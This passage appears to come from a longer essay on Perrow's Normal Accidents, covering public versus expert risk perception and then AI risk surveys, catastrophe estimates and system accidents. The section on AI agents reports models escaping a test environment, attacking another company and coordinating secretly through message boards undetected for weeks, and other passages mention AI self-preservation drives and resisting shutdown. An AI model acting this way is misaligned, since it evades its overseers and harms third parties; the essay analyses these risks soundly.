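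A nuclear engineer has no special authority to say how much freedom people should give up for electricity. But evidence about security could change somebody's mind about whether plutonium would in fact require an authoritarian state. Denying experts the final say also doesn't settle whose values should prevail. The League members ranked nuclear power first among thirty risks and the Active Club ranked it eighth, so the public had no single view for Perrow to defend.

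### A harmless technology that people fear

Perrow thinks people can fairly complain that experts leave out the public's "psychic costs" (p. 320). In a much bolder remark that Piccard quotes, he says people should avoid a technology that causes fear, even mistaken fear, because "unreasonable fears are nevertheless real fears".

Suppose a city adds something to its water that harms nobody and prevents ten deaths a year, but 50,000 residents believe it is poisoning them. Their anxiety is real and the city should take it seriously, but under Perrow's rule it would stop the treatment and let ten people die every year. Perrow moves from saying that fear is a harm to saying that people should avoid whatever causes it, without weighing that harm against the benefit. His rule would also let anybody who could frighten enough people block the treatment, including a company selling a rival one.

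The city could try to reassure the residents, though this may be difficult. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends burying nuclear waste in salt by going through the improbable ways it might escape. The audience may go home thinking that more could go wrong than they had realised. If the fear persists and another treatment works almost as well, the city has a good reason to switch. Perrow's remark is sensible in that situation, but an economist could reach the same answer by counting the residents' dread as a harm, so the dread gives people no reason to prefer social rationality to absolute rationality.

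### Objections to the fears and to the surveys

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Probability Neglect* (2002), argues that people feeling strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people were willing to pay about $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of an electric shock, and only about $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18. If people think about reactors as these subjects thought about shocks, engineers could make a reactor a hundred times safer without much reducing people's fear of it.

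Perrow's best reply is that the subjects in the experiment knew the probability, whereas nobody knew it for reactors. A committee that reviewed Rasmussen's study for the NRC was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty but could not say by how much. People can reasonably give less weight to a number that may be badly wrong. This reply does not justify ignoring probabilities when good records exist, as they do for air travel.

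Douglas and Wildavsky, whom Shrader-Frechette criticised for treating risks as social constructs, doubted that public fear was mainly about the hazards. In *Risk and Culture* (1982) they argued that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, and that its members choose which to fear in ways that support their way of life. They thought American environmental groups needed an outside threat, such as big business, to hold their voluntary members together. This may well explain why some people joined the campaign against reactors. But the same reasoning applies to engineers, whose confidence in reactors supports the institutions that employ them. Their argument also leaves open whether the fear is correct, since a group that campaigns against a chemical plant to keep its members loyal may still be right that the plant is dangerous.

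Other critics questioned whether the surveys had found a real difference between experts and the public. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the claim that experts judge risk by counting deaths rested largely on the fifteen experts in the 1979 survey. He also criticised group averages for concealing how much individuals differ. When he analysed individual ratings, dread and novelty explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001) and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently from the public, or more accurately. The later studies had not separated the effect of expertise from that of social and demographic differences. For example, men tend to rate risks lower than women do, so a mostly male group of experts may give low ratings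 for reasons unrelated to their training.

These criticisms weaken Perrow's use of the surveys, because his argument depends on experts and the public judging hazards by different standards. They don't much help the case for experts either, since Rowe and Wright found little sign that experts were more accurate than the public. But all these studies deal with the ratings experts give in a questionnaire. An engineer who spends a year on a fault tree may judge risk considerably better, or may repeat an error that everyone in the profession shares.

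### Distrust of organisations

In the afterword to the 1999 edition, Perrow defended the public by citing the sociologist William Freudenburg's work on opinion polls. Freudenburg found that the best predictor of concern about risks and environmental damage was how far people held large organisations accountable for their actions, ahead of political values and technical expertise. Perrow concluded that the public judges risk more subtly than the cognitive psychologists had allowed (p. 365).

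His account of the dioxin release at Seveso in Italy shows how people who knew no chemistry could still be right to distrust a firm and worry about its plant. According to Perrow (pp. 295–296), the Swiss drug firm Hoffmann-La Roche knew how dangerous dioxin was, and plant officials had instructions to pay their neighbours readily for farm animals that died. When the plant's reactor released a cloud of dioxin over the community, the officials avoided a panic by not telling anyone.

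Distrust is a less reliable guide to the hazard itself, because a dishonest firm can run a harmless plant. The polls also leave it unclear whether distrust causes fear, since people who are already afraid may look for an organisation to blame. In *Toward a Critical Sociology of Risk* (1999), the disaster sociologist Kathleen Tierney nevertheless urged her colleagues to focus less on how people perceive risks and more on how organisations and governments produce them. If she is right, social rationality should include asking who has the power to expose other people to danger, a question the nine rating scales left out.

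### Abandon, restrict, or tolerate and improve

Perrow finally turns his argument into policy with a chart. One axis is net catastrophic potential, which combines the potential for system accidents with the potential for component failure accidents. The other is the cost of alternatives. Piccard describes how he draws curves across the chart to divide technologies into three groups:

| Policy | Position on the chart | Perrow's examples |
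|---|---|---|
| Abandon | high catastrophic potential, cheap alternatives | nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | somewhat lower potential or costlier alternatives | some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | low potential, costly alternatives, or both | chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highway safety |

Neither axis of Perrow's chart measures dread, so the public's fears can affect a technology's position only by changing someone's estimate of its catastrophic potential or of what its replacement would cost. An engineer would have to help with the first estimate and an economist with the second. The chart therefore reintroduces the experts Perrow distrusts, along with a rougher form of cost-benefit analysis.

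The roughness is partly an advantage. Perrow can put nuclear power in the corner for abandonment without defending odds of two million to one, because he needs only to show that it could cause a much worse disaster than most technologies and that replacing it would be fairly cheap. But small errors matter for technologies near a curve, and the cost of replacing reactors depends heavily on whether it includes deaths from coal smoke, which he leaves out.

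The chart also depends on Perrow's own expert judgement, which failed badly in one case. He put chemical plants in the mildest category in the year of the Bhopal disaster. On page 120 he wrote that petrochemical plants, air pollution aside, had so far "contributed very little to human suffering". He was judging from past deaths, which he criticises the experts for doing two hundred pages later.

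## Expert and public disagreement over AI risk

Surveys show that the public sees more danger and less benefit in artificial intelligence (AI) than experts do, much as it does with nuclear reactors. But Perrow's argument fits AI only in part, because some of the people most worried about catastrophe are AI experts, while the public worries more about jobs.

### How experts and the public rate the risks

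Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts about things AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements on scales that the researchers converted to run from −100 to 100. On average, the public rated personal risk at 34.7, and the experts rated it at 19.3. Risk also mattered more to the public's overall opinion of AI. When the researchers predicted opinions from ratings of risk and benefit, risk had a weight of −0.361 for the public and −0.195 for the experts.

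Experts gave AI a far lower chance of destroying humanity than the public did (−76 against −20), but they rated that outcome as worse (−81 against −43). Their disagreement was mainly about probability. Both groups gave extinction a lower risk score than the statement that AI "supervises our private life". People who score surveillance as riskier than extinction are probably considering how likely they think each one is, so the gap between expert and public risk scores is weak evidence that the two groups have different values.

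The expert sample was also weak. Brauner and colleagues found the experts through professional contacts, published email addresses and referrals, and only about 25 experts rated each statement.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses larger samples of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. In 2024, 56 per cent of these experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women were optimistic, so a mostly male sample will exaggerate the gap between experts and the public. But expert women were still more optimistic than men in the general public, of whom 22 per cent were optimistic, so gender cannot explain the whole gap.

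The two groups agreed much more about what they wanted. Some 57 per cent of experts and 55 per cent of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and both groups worried more about lax regulation than about excessive regulation. The experts' trust in companies depended partly on where they worked. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. The experts at companies may be biased by their jobs, or they may know more about what companies do.

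### What the public fears most

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, polled almost 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and let them choose any of 20 possible harms that worried them. Job loss came first, at 64 per cent, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56 per cent) and misinformation (52 per cent). Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism also ranked above AI "going rogue", which came seventh or lower and worried between a quarter and a half of respondents.

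This differs from the pattern Perrow found in the reactor surveys. Losing a job to AI is involuntary and hard to prevent, but it does not kill hundreds of people at once. If public concern about AI is reasonable, something other than catastrophic potential must justify much of it.

People express more concern about catastrophe when asked other questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Pew's Eileen Yam told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the two main fears are that AI will erode human abilities and that nobody can really control it. These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic ranked harms by how many people worried about each one, not by how bad they thought it would be.

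Distrust of organisations, which Perrow emphasised in his 1999 afterword, is easier to find. Only 15 per cent of the Americans in Anthropic's poll trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts. This suggests that most of the distrust was not of expertise itself.

### Experts against experts

Perrow could treat the nuclear engineers as roughly one group, which is much harder to do with AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI (informally called "P(doom)") at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

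Field surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, whose beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that its users could control and switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Safety researchers rejected the idea that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Their agreement averaged 1.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.9 among academics.

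The clusters overlapped, however. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about concepts from AI safety research, and he suggests teaching these concepts more widely. But people may study safety because they are already worried. Only a tenth of those he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme Field was affiliated with.

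Experts inside AI companies also seem to expect powerful AI sooner than the public does, a difference with no close parallel in the nuclear dispute. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the staff and the public reason similarly about the consequences of powerful AI.

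### Estimates of catastrophe

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe vary enormously, partly because researchers ask about different events.

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | human extinction from AI this century | about 3% |
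| Forecasting tournaments | a catastrophe on the scale of 800 million deaths, by 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
| International AI experts, late 2025 | over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | mean 21.5% |
| Audience at a Harvard book talk, March 2026 | as in the 2023 survey, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | median 40–60% before the talk, 60–80% after |

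Kestin and Soares report the first and last rows. In the 2023 survey, researchers estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Half answered 5 per cent or less, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. A politician who quotes the mean will therefore give a figure about three times as high as one who quotes the median.

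The 89 people in the Harvard audience had chosen to hear Soares, who co-wrote the survey paper, explain why he thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they did not represent the general public. The event lasted about an hour and included counterarguments. Of those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten people who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The newcomers may have learned something important, but estimates that change this easily are a poor guide to the actual probability.

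The 21.5 per cent comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 participants judged 24 kinds of risk, each rating the severity of those within their own expertise. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, five stayed above 10 per cent.

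These figures cover catastrophes far short of extinction, such as a financial loss of just over $100 billion with no deaths. The chance of at least one catastrophe is not simply the sum of the 18 risks, because it depends on how they are correlated. If each had a 10 per cent chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If all 18 happened together or not at all, it would be 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated and that they did not estimate the combined chance. Engineers who calculate the chance of reactor failures face the same difficulty when several safety devices share a power supply.

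### Perrow's complaints applied to AI

Perrow objected to judging a technology by the deaths it has already caused. His objection applies strongly to AI, because there is no series of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Anyone who argues that AI cannot end civilisation because it has not done so yet makes the mistake Perrow criticised. Reactor engineers could draw fault trees and assign failure rates to valves and pumps, but AI experts disagree even about which failures to include in such a tree.

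The risk is also largely passive, since people who choose not to use a chatbot are still exposed to an epidemic that someone starts with AI's help, or a cyberattack on their bank. The experts in the Delphi study rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave most of the responsibility for prevention to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicines divide danger and responsibility in much the same way, but have mandatory standards and liability rules to protect the people exposed. They say comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

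Perrow's suspicion of people who profit from a technology is harder to apply to AI. AI companies earn money from their models and decide how quickly to release them, yet the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their warning could be true even if it also advertises how powerful their products are. Competition between these companies matters more. A developer that slows down to improve safety bears all the losses while everyone shares the benefit, so even managers who estimate the danger honestly may go ahead.

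Perrow's attack on absolute rationality is a problem for both sides of the AI debate. A P(doom) of 99 per cent is as much a calculated probability as the odds of two million to one against a reactor disaster, and nobody has a fault tree that could support either extreme for AI. Expected deaths can also be high even when the probability is low. A 5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive comes to 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of one in a thousand comes to 8 million. This calculation usually favoured the technology in the nuclear dispute, but for AI it can favour people who want to stop developing it.

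### Should policy use these probabilities?

Saeri and colleagues argue for using expert estimates of risk because governments and companies have limited resources and must decide which dangers to deal with first. They also argue that many existing frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and would probably require action. But they describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and admit that small changes to their definitions could move a risk across the 10 per cent threshold.

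Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to estimate the probability of extinction. They trace how a hazard might lead to real damage, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it, become a catastrophe for civilisation, prevent recovery and end in a permanent loss. They argue that each of these steps needs separate evidence.

Their six-step sequence also helps explain why experts can disagree so widely. Someone who gives each step a 50 per cent chance, assuming the previous one has happened, gets a total of 1.6 per cent (0.5⁶), while someone who gives each step 80 per cent gets 26 per cent (0.8⁶). Some steps could happen together and other routes to the same outcome exist, so neither number is a forecast. But fairly modest disagreements about each step can multiply into a large disagreement about the total.

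Uncertainty is a poor excuse for ignoring the danger. Suppose that somebody is 90 per cent confident that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, but gives 10 per cent credence to experts who put it at 20 per cent. Their combined estimate is 2.1 per cent:

(0.90 × 0.001) + (0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 0.021

That is 21 times the figure they thought most likely. A person who starts at 99 per cent and makes the same allowance for the 20 per cent estimate ends up at about 91 per cent, so doubt should change the optimist's estimate far more in proportion. A rough probability can therefore justify precautions that would make sense at 2 per cent as well as at 20, but it can't settle whether to adopt a policy that makes sense only above some exact figure.

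### Whether AI has system accidents

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed the AI of that time on Perrow's chart as complex but loosely coupled. Older translation programs worked in stages, and programmers could check each one. A neural network does the whole job at once, with no intermediate stage where programmers could catch an error. Coupling was loose because few systems then connected one model to another. Bianchi and colleagues expected this to change and suggested ways to keep coupling loose. For example, a car that takes instructions through a language model could ask the driver to confirm them before acting.

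AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have since made the question more urgent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) discusses an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, after agents had communicated secretly through message boards. The agents cooperated in ways their developers did not expect, which is a good example of interactive complexity. It is less clear whether the system was tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures took thirteen seconds, whereas an OpenAI executive quoted in the commentary described agents that operated "undetected for weeks". People had time to intervene but did not know they needed to.

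The commentary recommends learning from such accidents, as computer scientists did after the Morris worm, a program that disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988 and led to the first national team for computer emergencies. Perrow did consider accepting accidents in this way, though the commentary claims he never did. His chart lists "tolerate and improve" as one of three policies. A more serious problem is that learning from accidents works only if the early ones are small. The AI incident was strong evidence against trusting test environments to contain AI agents, but much weaker evidence about whether AI could cause mass deaths.

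Other writers develop the case that Perrow's theory generally fits AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI systems increasingly show feedback loops and cascading effects. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises developers for confusing safety with better performance, a useful warning because more reliable parts do not prevent unexpected interactions between them. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that anyone applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment has to show how its parts interact, not just call the system complex.

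Perrow's theory also leaves out some of the worst possibilities. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies the theory to risks that emerge from many interactions, but classes the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons as linear. A malicious person could get help from a capable model, make a weapon and release it without anything malfunctioning. Making systems simpler or more loosely coupled would do little to prevent this, but restricting dangerous capabilities might help.

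### Forecasts and values

Perrow's defence of the public would be more persuasive for AI if the public had a record of judging the technology well. Even forecasters have sometimes been badly wrong about the speed of progress. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems became capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, more than ten years earlier than forecasters had predicted. According to Brauner and colleagues, experts usually predict future developments only slightly better than lay people do.

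AI experts' small advantage is a modest reason to prefer their forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do, but it does not show that the public is too frightened. The public expects slower progress than Anthropic's staff do, which would, if anything, lead it to underestimate dangers that require very capable systems. The Olympiad result is also a reason to be wary of low estimates of the risk of catastrophe from forecasters who assumed slow progress. It does not show how far to raise those estimates, because the outcome also depends on how well people control the systems.

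A good forecast of AI's capabilities also does not give anyone authority over values. An engineer may correctly predict that AI will do most office work by 2030, and the office workers may still reasonably object to losing their jobs. In Anthropic's poll, 44 per cent of Americans named prioritising safety over growth as one of the three measures most likely to make AI benefit humanity. Someone who learned that progress was faster than expected could hold that view more firmly or decide that the benefits were now worth more risk, depending on their values.

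### Where advanced AI falls on Perrow's policy chart

Perrow's policy chart compares a technology's catastrophic potential with the cost of its alternatives. Placing AI on it is an inference from his method, and the result depends on which assumptions one accepts:

| Catastrophic potential | Cost of alternatives | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Low, because people can reliably control or switch off AI | High, because doing without it delays cures and economic growth | Tolerate and improve |
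| High, because control may fail or people may misuse it | High | Restrict |
| High | Low, because existing or specialised systems provide most of the benefits | Abandon |

In the debate over nuclear reactors, both sides accepted that a core could melt, and they argued about how often it would happen and how many people would die. Some AI experts deny that advanced systems will have goals of their own, so they dispute whether a catastrophe caused by such goals is possible. More accidents involving today's AI agents could provide evidence about this, as could better tests of whether developers can stop a system that resists them. Someone who thinks AI will always obey its users may still worry about deliberate misuse, which needs a separate judgement because Perrow based his measure of catastrophic potential on accidents.

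The cost of alternatives depends on what people propose to give up. Bianchi and colleagues write that "abandoning AI is not an option" because so many hopes for the future depend on it. That is plausible for AI as a whole, including programs that analyze scans or translate documents. It is much less obvious for the most powerful general-purpose systems, since a government could stop their development and keep the rest. Leveson and colleagues objected that one position on Perrow's chart of industries cannot describe every design in an industry, and the same objection applies to AI.

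The losses from abandoning advanced AI also depend on what other countries do. If all the leading developers stopped together, each would lose some benefits but none would fall behind a rival. A country that stopped alone would lose the benefits and might still face danger from systems built elsewhere. Perrow's example of nuclear power raises this problem less, because a country that closes its reactors removes most of the danger of a meltdown on its own territory. For advanced AI, whether "abandon" is realistic depends partly on whether governments can agree to stop and check that everyone complies.
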